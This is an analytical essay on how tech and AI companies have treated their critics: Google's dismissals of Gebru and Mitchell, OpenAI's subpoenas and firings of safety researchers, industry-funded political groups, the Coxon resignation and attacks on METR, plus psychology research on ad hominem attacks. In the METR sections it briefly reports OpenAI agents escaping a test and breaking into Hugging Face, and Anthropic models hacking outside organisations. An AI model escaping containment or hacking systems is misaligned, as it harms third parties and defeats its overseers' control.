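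On 10 June 2020, during the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd, Amazon stopped police use of its face-recognition technology for a year. Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* said the pause might give Congress time to pass rules, and conceded nothing about accuracy. Evan Greer, of the campaign group Fight for the Future, called the pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt" (Fortune (2020)). In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause without giving an end date or a reason (Associated Press, *Amazon to continue pause on police use of facial recognition*).

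A former employee, Charles Forrest, later claimed in a British legal case that Amazon had broken the pause by selling the service to UK police. Amazon denies this (Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*). Amazon still sells Rekognition. In November 2026 reporters found that the Israeli military had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to use Rekognition. Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance* notes that this does not establish that Amazon broke its own policies.

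A lawsuit in Missouri could eventually open some of Amazon's files. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after St. Louis police ran a blurry image of a masked attacker through a face-recognition system. In August 2026 he added AWS to his lawsuit, calling the system defective, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit*. AWS replied that its terms forbid police to use face comparison in criminal investigations, and that it didn't know how St. Louis had used the service. The suit isn't about how Amazon treated its critics, but if it reaches discovery, Gatlin's lawyers could ask what the company knew about errors on darker faces, and staff emails on that subject may also discuss the audit.

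### Google and the paper on language models

Gebru had joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 the two of them wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues. The paper was about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next words. The researchers argued that training the models uses a great deal of energy, and that text from the web over-represents some people's views and is too plentiful to document properly. They also warned that readers may trust fluent text that has no understanding behind it. Google was already using a large language model in its search engine.

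Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, gave the company's account in an email to staff that he also made public. He said the paper had come in for approval a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had been submitted without waiting for reviewers' comments. He said reviewers then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including telling her whom managers had consulted, and the company accepted her resignation.

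Gebru says that Google fired her. By her account, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, without saying who had objected. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. While she was on holiday in early December, a manager wrote that her employment would end immediately, citing an email in which she had told colleagues to stop wasting effort on the company's diversity work. The two accounts overlap more than the words "resigned" and "fired" suggest, because Gebru did give an ultimatum and Google chose the day she left.

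Dean's criticisms of the paper were a rebuttal, and at least one weakness was real. The paper repeated an outside estimate that designing and training one language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 a group of researchers that included Dean put the figure at about 3.2 tonnes, roughly 88 times lower, but they had Google's records, which the outside researchers had lacked. A footnote could have dealt with the problem. Peer reviewers accepted the paper, and it appeared in March 2021. Its warnings about biased training data and misplaced trust have held up well. Its claim that the models have no understanding is still disputed, and is harder to defend now that they can solve difficult mathematical problems.

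Whether Google applied its "bar" fairly is a separate question. Colleagues of Gebru published internal figures suggesting that reviewers often got a day's notice or less, and one Google researcher said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive information, never for the quality of the literature review. Brian Martin's double standard test suits this case, because Google could show that it had stopped other papers for similar omissions, or its critics could show that it had let worse ones through. The reviewers' written comments, and messages showing whether anyone outside research had wanted the paper stopped, would also help settle whether this was a scientific disagreement or an attempt to suppress criticism.

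Nearly 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google. He promised a review, but the company did not publish its findings. Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned in April 2021.

### Mitchell's dismissal and the harassment

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account after she had reportedly used automated scripts to search her messages for evidence that the company had discriminated against Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, citing violations of its code of conduct and "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about unfair treatment by race and sex.

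The charge against Mitchell has no bearing on whether language models are risky, but it could still justify a dismissal. Most companies forbid staff to copy confidential files, and collecting evidence of discrimination may be the only way to prove it. Her case was therefore an employment dispute, which may also have been retaliation. To decide, an outsider would need to know what she copied, how Google treated other employees who did the same, and whether anyone had proposed removing her before the search began. (OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 raise similar questions.)

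After Gebru left, strangers online also harassed both women and questioned their competence, some from accounts that were apparently used for little else. No public evidence shows that Google encouraged or paid for the harassment, so it does not count as a discrediting campaign by the company. Dean's public statement that the paper was below standard gave the harassers a respectable source to quote, though he could hardly have defended the decision without giving his reasons.

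Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Google went on to build much larger language models. Neither woman is known to have sued Google over her departure, so no court has ordered the company to produce its emails about them.

### Review before publication

Merck did not employ Gurkirpal Singh, so it had to phone his boss at Stanford. Google employed Gebru and made the systems she studied, so it could ask her to withdraw a paper before anyone outside the company had read it. Hayes says Novartis used a research contract in the same way.

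A company's review of papers before publication can keep trade secrets, users' private data and unfixed security flaws from being published, and can catch errors that outside reviewers miss, but it can also remove findings because they are embarrassing. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", including face analysis and bias, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff. One manager told researchers working on a paper about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

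Such reviews can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose a company's researchers write 20 papers on its products, 10 of which report serious faults, and reviewers block five of those 10. Of the 15 papers that outsiders see, a third report serious faults, instead of half. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because a blocked paper usually leaves no public trace.

The practice continued after Gebru's departure. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tightened its publication rules and was holding some strategically important papers for six months. Some current and former staff said it had become harder to publish work that reflected badly on Google's models. The company said it still published hundreds of papers a year. Protecting commercial secrets would explain much of the delay. An outside body could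 test the staff's complaint by comparing how long favourable and unfavourable papers wait for approval, but it would need a list of the papers Google rejected.

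## AI companies and their safety critics, 2025 to 2026

Google employed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, but most of the people who clashed with AI companies in 2025 and 2026 were outsiders, such as advocacy groups, a researcher who had just quit, and an organisation that tests models. The attacks on them came from companies, investors, politicians, political groups with industry money, and commentators whom nobody seems to have paid. The three questions apply to a charge from any of these sources. In most of these disputes, the hardest thing to establish is whether a company or industry paid for or directed the attack.

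### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it, and later sued it for allegedly abandoning its non-profit origins. He also owns a rival, xAI. In 2025, while the case was under way, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it, seeking their files. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and it can be sent to people who are not part of the lawsuit. In the tobacco and Vioxx cases, by contrast, discovery had given critics access to the companies' files.

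Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company and had helped draft SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025). Calvin says a sheriff came to his home to deliver one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI asked who funded Encode and whether it had any contact with Musk. It also requested Calvin's communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, received a nearly identical demand, which also covered his communications with journalists.

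Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext "to intimidate their critics and imply that Elon is behind all of them". He said that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to anyone there. Johnston thought that OpenAI might want to find out whom it needed to buy off, or to bury his group in paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. (They let a revised plan go ahead that October.)

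Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied all this. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and pointed out that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, although Calvin alleges that it asked the governor in a letter for changes that would have gutted the bill.

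OpenAI's subpoenas stemmed from a suspicion that a rival was secretly paying its critics, which was worth checking. If Musk had funded Encode, that would be a reason to trust its account of OpenAI a little less, though it would have no bearing on whether SB 53 was a good law. OpenAI also made its demands under its own name. But it asked for too much. A list of donors and any correspondence with Musk would have mostly settled the question, and Johnston said he would happily have answered it if asked. OpenAI could reply that a narrow request would miss a rival working through intermediaries. That might justify asking about dealings with other advocacy groups, but it is a poor reason to ask what Calvin had told students and legislators about a bill.

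Some of OpenAI's staff were uneasy. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "certainly out to get us" but wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and said he might be risking his career by saying so. He warned that abuses of power come from many small, borderline choices that nobody resists. The Decoder mentions no court ruling on whether the demands were too broad. Nobody disputes that OpenAI directed the subpoenas, but its motive is contested, and no internal email has surfaced like the kind that revealed SmithKline Beecham's intentions towards John Buse.

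### Political groups with industry money

OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its own name, but much of the rougher treatment of AI's critics has come from political groups whose links to the companies are less clear. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), has spent millions opposing candidates who regulated AI companies or tried to. That is ordinary electoral politics, but most of the complaints about underhand methods concern the super PAC's non-profit sister organisation, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

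The newsletter Obsolete, which is strongly critical of both groups, describes three sets of findings by reporters. The findings differ considerably in how closely they fit the definition of a discrediting campaign.

The best known case involves paid influencers. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering people deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Build American AI was behind the campaign, and one of its agencies had approached Lorenz herself. Any influencers who took the money and hid it became third-party allies. But the videos were meant to frighten people about China, and discrediting American researchers was not their stated purpose.

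The second finding fits the definition much better. A week before Lorenz's article, Johnston reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform, that an outside vendor had apparently used it without permission, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. It did not dispute that the group was paying the vendor. Its account may be true, but a client would say the same if it were false. In the atrazine case, the public learned how closely Syngenta worked with its consultants only when a court unsealed the files.

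Lorenz and Johnston also linked Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. "John Doomer" posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on property belonging to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. People associated with the super PAC had blamed that sort of language for attacks on Altman, so if Build American AI ran the account, it was faking the extremism that its allies condemned.

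The three questions are hard to apply to "John Doomer" because the account accused no one. It relied on impersonation, like the false identities used to attack Ignacio Chapela over genetically modified maize. Readers who think people worried about AI are violent will probably listen less to all of them, including those who publish data.

Reporters have identified some of the donors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, also funds some of the political advocacy. WIRED reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane told the magazine that he took no part in its daily decisions and had given it no feedback since the launch. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, that it has provided neither group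 with "funding or any other support", and that it doesn't direct or even see what Leading the Future does.

There is some evidence against OpenAI's account. In June 2026 Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, and the company again denied being one. Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. This is evidence of what congressional staff believe, and they could be wrong. Teddy Schleifer of the *New York Times* pointed out that when a donation is personal, a company can disown the money or take credit for it as it pleases. On the other hand, a well-known pseudonymous OpenAI employee said that Leading the Future and the company's policy staff had "entirely opposite views on certain issues".

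An OpenAI executive's money is behind the super PAC, and the company's lobbyist reportedly helped to create it. Leamer, who should know, alleged in his message that the company provided funding, but OpenAI contradicts this. None of this shows that OpenAI told anyone to attack a particular critic. A third group, Innovation Council Action, also has industry affiliations, according to Johnston, and has ties to the All-In podcast, which has ties to the White House. These affiliations do not show who funds the group.

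### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew more than 170 million views. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon when inviting colleagues to a private briefing on the dangers of AI.

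Several former colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humanity within the next decade at more than 10%. His estimate supports Coxon's claim about what people in the industry believe, although it covers a longer period.

The accusations began within a day. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center saw "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Thayer noted that well-known campaigners on AI risk had spread the thread in its first minutes. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two investors in Anthropic, fund much of the AI-risk movement. Musk, who unlike most of the commentators runs a competing AI company, called the affair a "psy op". The theory behind these remarks is that public fear leads to regulation, which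 established companies can afford and newcomers can't.

Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) added that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation. Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, was one of the first three prominent people to repost Coxon. Townhall conceded that none of this "necessarily disproves" what Coxon said. Althouse's *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026) quoted the *Washington Post* as saying that people on the right had called Coxon a plant "with little evidence", and objected, fairly, that a little evidence is more than none.

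Pirate Wires is a publication about technology and politics whose founder, Mike Solana, has also worked as an executive at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. On 24 September, Pirate Wires reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been booking Coxon's interviews. Pirate Wires based this on two unnamed sources and an email from the firm. One source said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. The firm represents several people in the AI risk movement, and Gebru has also been a client, according to Asianet Newsable.

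On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with "any third parties as far as this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered "Not at all". According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), DEY. was emailing to book him for another interview that same day. Coxon made a narrower claim to the *Washington Post*, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. He admitted gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread it, but presented that as something he did afterwards.

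Coxon's statement to the *Post* is consistent with an email written the day after his thread. His answer to Baier is much harder to defend, unless he thought the question was about his decision to speak out. If the unnamed source is right about Soares, somebody told the firm about the resignation beforehand, and the statement to the *Post* would also be in doubt. Neither Coxon nor DEY. had responded to Pirate Wires when it published.

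The charges against Coxon vary widely in how much they matter:

| Charge | Who made it | If true, is his warning less likely to be right? | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He spent less than two months at Anthropic | Jordan Schachtel, a writer | Slightly, where he relies on what he saw there | In part; RedState gives about four months |
| Moskovitz's foundation gave him $20,000 in 2022 | Townhall | Barely | Yes, if the foundation confirms it |
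| Campaigners reposted him within 15 minutes | Thayer | No | Yes, from the times on X |
| A communications firm booked his interviews | Pirate Wires | No, but it bears on his honesty | In part, from one email and two unnamed sources |
| The affair was a "psy op" | Musk | Yes, if it means Coxon was lying about what he and his colleagues believe | No, there is nothing specific to check |

Like the tobacco executive Jeffrey Wigand, Coxon was partly a witness, so his honesty matters somewhat. But he testified mainly to what researchers inside these companies believe, and Hubinger and others have said much the same under their own names. The rest was a forecast, which is no less likely because a publicist arranged the interviews. Coxon also seems to have had no financial reason to help Anthropic. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he told Axios he had left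 before his shares vested, although RedState says he still holds shares in OpenAI.

Some critics accept that Coxon was sincere. Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build general AI, thinks Coxon's fears are "heartfelt" but that he was already a committed member of the AI-risk movement who chose his moment and used its "well-honed media manipulation playbook". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Goertzel objects to the common press account of an ordinary programmer who one day became frightened. His correction is fair, and Coxon could have been both sincere and deliberate in how he sought publicity.

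### Who spread the attacks

Johnston (2026) accused the people who had alleged a hidden campaign of running one themselves. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by Model Republic, he collected more than 10,000 tweets with keyword searches and AI tools. He identified dozens of accounts and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) Posts using each line of attack increased sharply just after Coxon's resignation.

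Johnston concluded that a network of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political operatives had generated and amplified much of the backlash. He named Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast and a lobbying group called Alliance for the Future. He also found that people with no known industry ties had posted heavily. They included Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and a few people on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

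Johnston has an obvious interest in this, because OpenAI had subpoenaed his own group a year earlier and he had been investigating Build American AI for months. His funding and his grievances are reasons to check his work, as Claire Ernhart's lead-industry grants were reasons to check hers. His method is also a problem because he searched for accounts pushing a particular narrative. His data can suggest who was loudest among them, but can't show what share of all scepticism about AI risk came from industry.

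The timing is also ambiguous. If 40 accounts all attacked effective altruism on 9 September, they might have received the same briefing or read the same viral thread. Unusual wording or a mistake that appeared in many of the messages would help to separate these explanations, and invoices would be much stronger evidence. The tobacco industry's letters to journals looked spontaneous until historians found bills showing that the industry had paid for them.

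Johnston is cautious in places, writing that "various signs suggest" an industry push and granting that the groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve scepticism too. Much of what he describes also happened in the open. Donald Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX", and the White House retweeted a call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". These are public statements of policy, and the White House may have reasons for them that are unrelated to the companies. Andreessen Horowitz has a more direct interest as an investor, but a venture capital firm can be expected to argue publicly against regulation.

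Similarly, writers at the conservative sites that attacked Coxon don't need a company to tell them what to think. The sites are less independent of each other than they seem, since Townhall Media owns Townhall, RedState and a third site, Twitchy.

### METR and its chief executive

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an outside organisation that tests developers' AI models. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. It is best known for measuring the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete alone. In August 2026 it reported on how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

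METR became a target in September, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to AI companies. Anthropic had just arranged for METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked other organisations. The *New York Post* then published an article on METR's connections. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) repeats the article's main points: that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate of Amodei's, that Barnes had close ties to effective altruism at university, and that several staff came from Oxford, where the movement is strong.

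Other writers soon added political labels to the article's account of METR. *NYPost Looks Into Anthropic CEO's Woke Handpicked AI Watchdog Group* (Brett T., 2026), a piece for Twitchy, called METR "woke", and *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants* (Eagleman, 2026) called it "far-left". A reader might think that several people had looked into METR, but the pieces all relied on the *Post*. Johnston suspects, but has not shown, that friendly parties planted some of the tabloid stories about AI's critics.

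The labels are irrelevant to METR's measurements, because an organisation's politics don't change how many hours of work an AI system can do. Barnes's connection with effective altruism is slightly more relevant. METR's work involves judgment, for instance about whether an agent was trying to deceive anyone, and a person who already expects AI to be dangerous may see deception more readily. But the *Post* could equally have argued that her time at OpenAI and DeepMind might incline her towards the companies. The Blaze identified no test result that it thought she had distorted.

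The charge about METR's funding is stronger. Bass (2026) claimed in a post on X that METR depends on Anthropic's success because Moskovitz's foundation, which holds Anthropic shares, funds much of the movement that supports METR. He concluded, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." The post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos repeated the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* and said it had not checked it.

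Bass valued the shares at more than $7.7 billion. Forbes had estimated that Moskovitz and his wife gave away up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, so Bass's figure is the most the shares could have been worth at that price. The later funding links are less certain. The foundation's latest available tax filing doesn't mention Anthropic by name. Alexander Berger, who runs Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models for testing.

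Even if every link holds, the "payroll" claim is wrong, because a donor who owns shares in a company is not the company. There would still be a conflict of interest. A foundation that gains when Anthropic does well may not consciously pressure anyone, but METR's staff would know where the money came from. The scrutiny is relevant, and METR would be wise to answer it by publishing its donors and the size of each gift. Bass also does well on the second and third questions, because he signed his post and most of his evidence is public records.

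Bass's theory also predicts that METR will exaggerate what AI can do, because its funders need the public to be afraid of AI. Outsiders can check this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two results from that November that go the other way. METR asked AI models to design new tests, and its staff judged none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. But a heavily redacted METR study earlier the same month claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, which alarmed a lot of people. One month of mixed results can't refute Bass, but an organization trying to spread fear wouldn't produce results like these.

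No company has been shown to have directed the attack on METR. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* was a rebuttal that did not use the tactics of that attack. It argued that METR's tasks were unrealistic and its sample of human testers was small and biased.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR was also central to a dispute inside OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

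Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, each gave a different account of the reason. In posts reproduced or summarised in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him, without putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. It didn't say what he had told METR or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean it suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), she said that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove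 it, and that she told the executive "within minutes" of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

On 8 October three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published an open letter to its safety committees, saying that the company's public and private remarks about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They denied giving The Information, a news site, details of new OpenAI models that are harder to monitor. They also asked the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models. Researchers can often catch an AI system planning to misbehave by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and the three feared that newer designs would make this impossible. Korbak, one of the three, believes that OpenAI dismissed him for raising that concern. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they urged the company not to use the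 affair as a "pretext" for dropping its plan to bring in outside auditors.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. It said that an investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. The company agreed with the researchers that monitoring is important, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there had been a "pattern of misconduct" but did not directly answer a question about which policies the three had broken. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also found that the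 company gave no more detail.

Even if true, OpenAI's charges would not make the researchers' warnings less likely to be right, and OpenAI says it shares their main concern. The charges don't undermine METR's report on Hugging Face either. If Korbak told METR more than he should have, its investigators had more evidence to work with. False information would have been a problem, but nobody has suggested he gave them any. OpenAI made the accusations openly, so the second question is not a problem. It does badly on the third because it has publicly accused three named people of betraying its trust without saying how.

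The company may have a good reason for its silence. Employers usually keep personnel matters private, and if the breach involved trade secrets, describing it could make things worse. The company also has a legitimate interest in deciding what its staff share with outsiders, even trustworthy ones. But it could have said less. It said the letter left out part of the story, an accusation the researchers couldn't answer in detail.

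A neutral investigator could resolve much of this without publishing any secrets. Wang's case should be the easiest, because a request to the IT department and a message to an executive are both timestamped. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had the support of board members and executives, so the investigator could compare the documents with what those people had approved. Korbak's case is harder, because the researchers say OpenAI was writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Brian Martin's double standard test would help here, because other employees must have talked to METR too, and OpenAI could say how it treated them.

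In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it wasn't clear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the company's team for controlling future, more powerful AI, and Izmailov had spent time on it. These two cases don't establish a pattern of retaliation, since safety researchers may have more reason than other staff to talk to outsiders.

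As in Mitchell's case at Google, the dismissals may have been justified or retaliatory, and the company holds most of the evidence. When Bot Mutiny published its account on 11 October, it knew of no outside review that had tested either side's claims.

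## What personal attacks do to public belief and to other researchers

Most people who read that OpenAI had accused three safety researchers of a breach of trust will never learn whether the accusation was true. Americans who saw the Tobacco Institute's advertisements about Takeshi Hirayama were in much the same position. Psychologists have tested how readers respond to such accusations, usually by accusing an invented person of something and asking people what they now think.

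### Which accusations lower belief in a finding

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared six accusations in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. Participants read 24 short scientific claims, 12 of them decoys that hid the study's purpose. The other 12 were attributed to named researchers and covered topics participants were unlikely to know about, such as whether a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six of these appeared alone, and the other six each came with a sentence making a different accusation.

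Barnes and colleagues asked participants to rate every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose), and told them to judge whether the claim was true, not what they thought of the researcher. They subtracted each rating from the average that the same claim got without an accusation, so a result of −1 means the accusation moved people one point towards disbelief. They did this with 439 students at five American colleges and then with 199 adults from across the United States.

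| Accusation | Shift among students | Shift among adults |
|---|---|---|
| He made up data in an earlier study | −0.79 (*d* = 0.58) | −0.93 (*d* = 0.65) |
| He made up data in this study | −0.70 (*d* = 0.51) | −0.67 (*d* = 0.50) |
| This study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 (*d* = 0.44) | −0.57 (*d* = 0.39) |
| He had a financial tie to a company that the finding favoured | −0.59 (*d* = 0.41) | −0.83 (*d* = 0.58) |
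| Colleagues consider him sloppy | −0.15 (*d* = 0.11) | −0.12 (*d* = 0.08) |
| His doctorate came from a university with low standards | −0.07 (*d* = 0.05) | −0.07 (*d* = 0.06) |

The figure *d* is the shift divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers varied. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

In both experiments by Barnes and colleagues, the differences among the four most damaging accusations were small enough to be chance, and charges of carelessness and poor education had no significant effect. The researchers had expected fraud in the study itself to do the most damage, followed by a flaw in the study, with purely personal charges doing less. Instead, a financial tie damaged a claim about as much as proven fraud did. Among adults it did slightly more damage than fraud in the study itself, though that difference could easily be chance.

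This result is strange if readers were judging each charge by how much it bears on the finding, because invented data make a study worthless, while a payment only weakens it. Carelessness should have mattered too, since careless work is more often wrong, although the "sloppy" sentence only reported what unnamed colleagues felt.

But readers may not have been equating payment with fraud. One of the claims averaged 3.03 on its own, only slightly on the believing side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5. If the others were similar, readers' belief was weak to begin with, and a shift of 0.6 to 0.9 left them roughly neutral. Almost any serious reason for doubt would then look as strong as any other. To explain why fraud in the study did no more damage than a flaw in it, Barnes and colleagues similarly suggest that an accusation can do little further damage once another has used up a reader's trust.

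The experiment also differs from the corporate cases in two ways. The scientist's finding favoured the company that paid him, whereas companies accuse their critics of taking money from rivals, lawyers or activists. The questionnaire also stated the accusation as fact without attributing it to anyone, so the results describe readers who accept a charge and don't show how people react when they wonder why Syngenta is making it. The results do suggest why a company would hide its payments to friendly scientists. If readers had known who was paying for the letters about Stanton Glantz, the letters would probably have persuaded fewer people.

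The second experiment repeated the first, but the same team ran both and used the same claims. Barnes told PsyPost (2018) that organisations should wait for "some form of replication" before reacting to the result on conflicts of interest. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

### Insults and trust in scientists generally

Some attacks contain no accusation worth checking. In *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder showed 1,246 Germans two social media posts by invented scientists. Half the participants also saw abusive comments under the posts, such as one asking which fake university the scientist had graduated from and another saying that anyone so ugly should not have an account.

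The abuse lowered trust in the scientists from 3.65 to 3.39 on a five-point scale (*d* = 0.32). The drop was larger among men than among women, and larger among people who already thought of scientists as a self-serving elite. But the abuse did not change belief in a claim the researchers attributed to one of the scientists, that rising carbon dioxide threatens human nutrition. Readers rated the claim 3.35 with the abuse and 3.27 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

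The null result on the claim is weaker than it looks, because participants saw the claim only later in the questionnaire, and many probably already had views about carbon dioxide. The researchers also excluded 1,645 people who failed attention checks, more than they kept, and people scrolling on their phones may read less carefully than those who remained. Still, the result fits what Barnes and colleagues found about the low-standards doctorate. Insults seem to lower people's opinion of the scientist more than their belief in the finding, so a company that wants people to doubt a finding would do better to allege hidden money.

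Egelhofer and colleagues also found that the abuse barely changed trust in scientists in general (3.71 against 3.69). According to the Harvard Kennedy School, American surveys have shown high and broadly stable trust in scientists for decades, although Democrats now express far more trust than Republicans, who were slightly ahead in the 1970s. The Daily Climate reports that attacks on science during Donald Trump's first term did not significantly erode public trust, but Chan (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in Science*, reports a decline since early 2025. None of these surveys can separate the effect of attacks on scientists from that of the pandemic or party politics, and they provide little evidence about campaigns against one person.

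### Whether a correction repairs the damage

Psychologists have known for decades that people go on using information after they learn it is false. They call this the continued influence effect. In a typical experiment, which *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes, participants read that a waterworks shut down after numerous fish died because a company had dumped toxic chemicals. A later passage clears the company, but participants still tend to hold it responsible. (A company can be the victim of a false charge too.)

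According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, false information can keep influencing people who remember the correction, and even people whom researchers warned about this effect in advance. Warnings could still weaken the effect.

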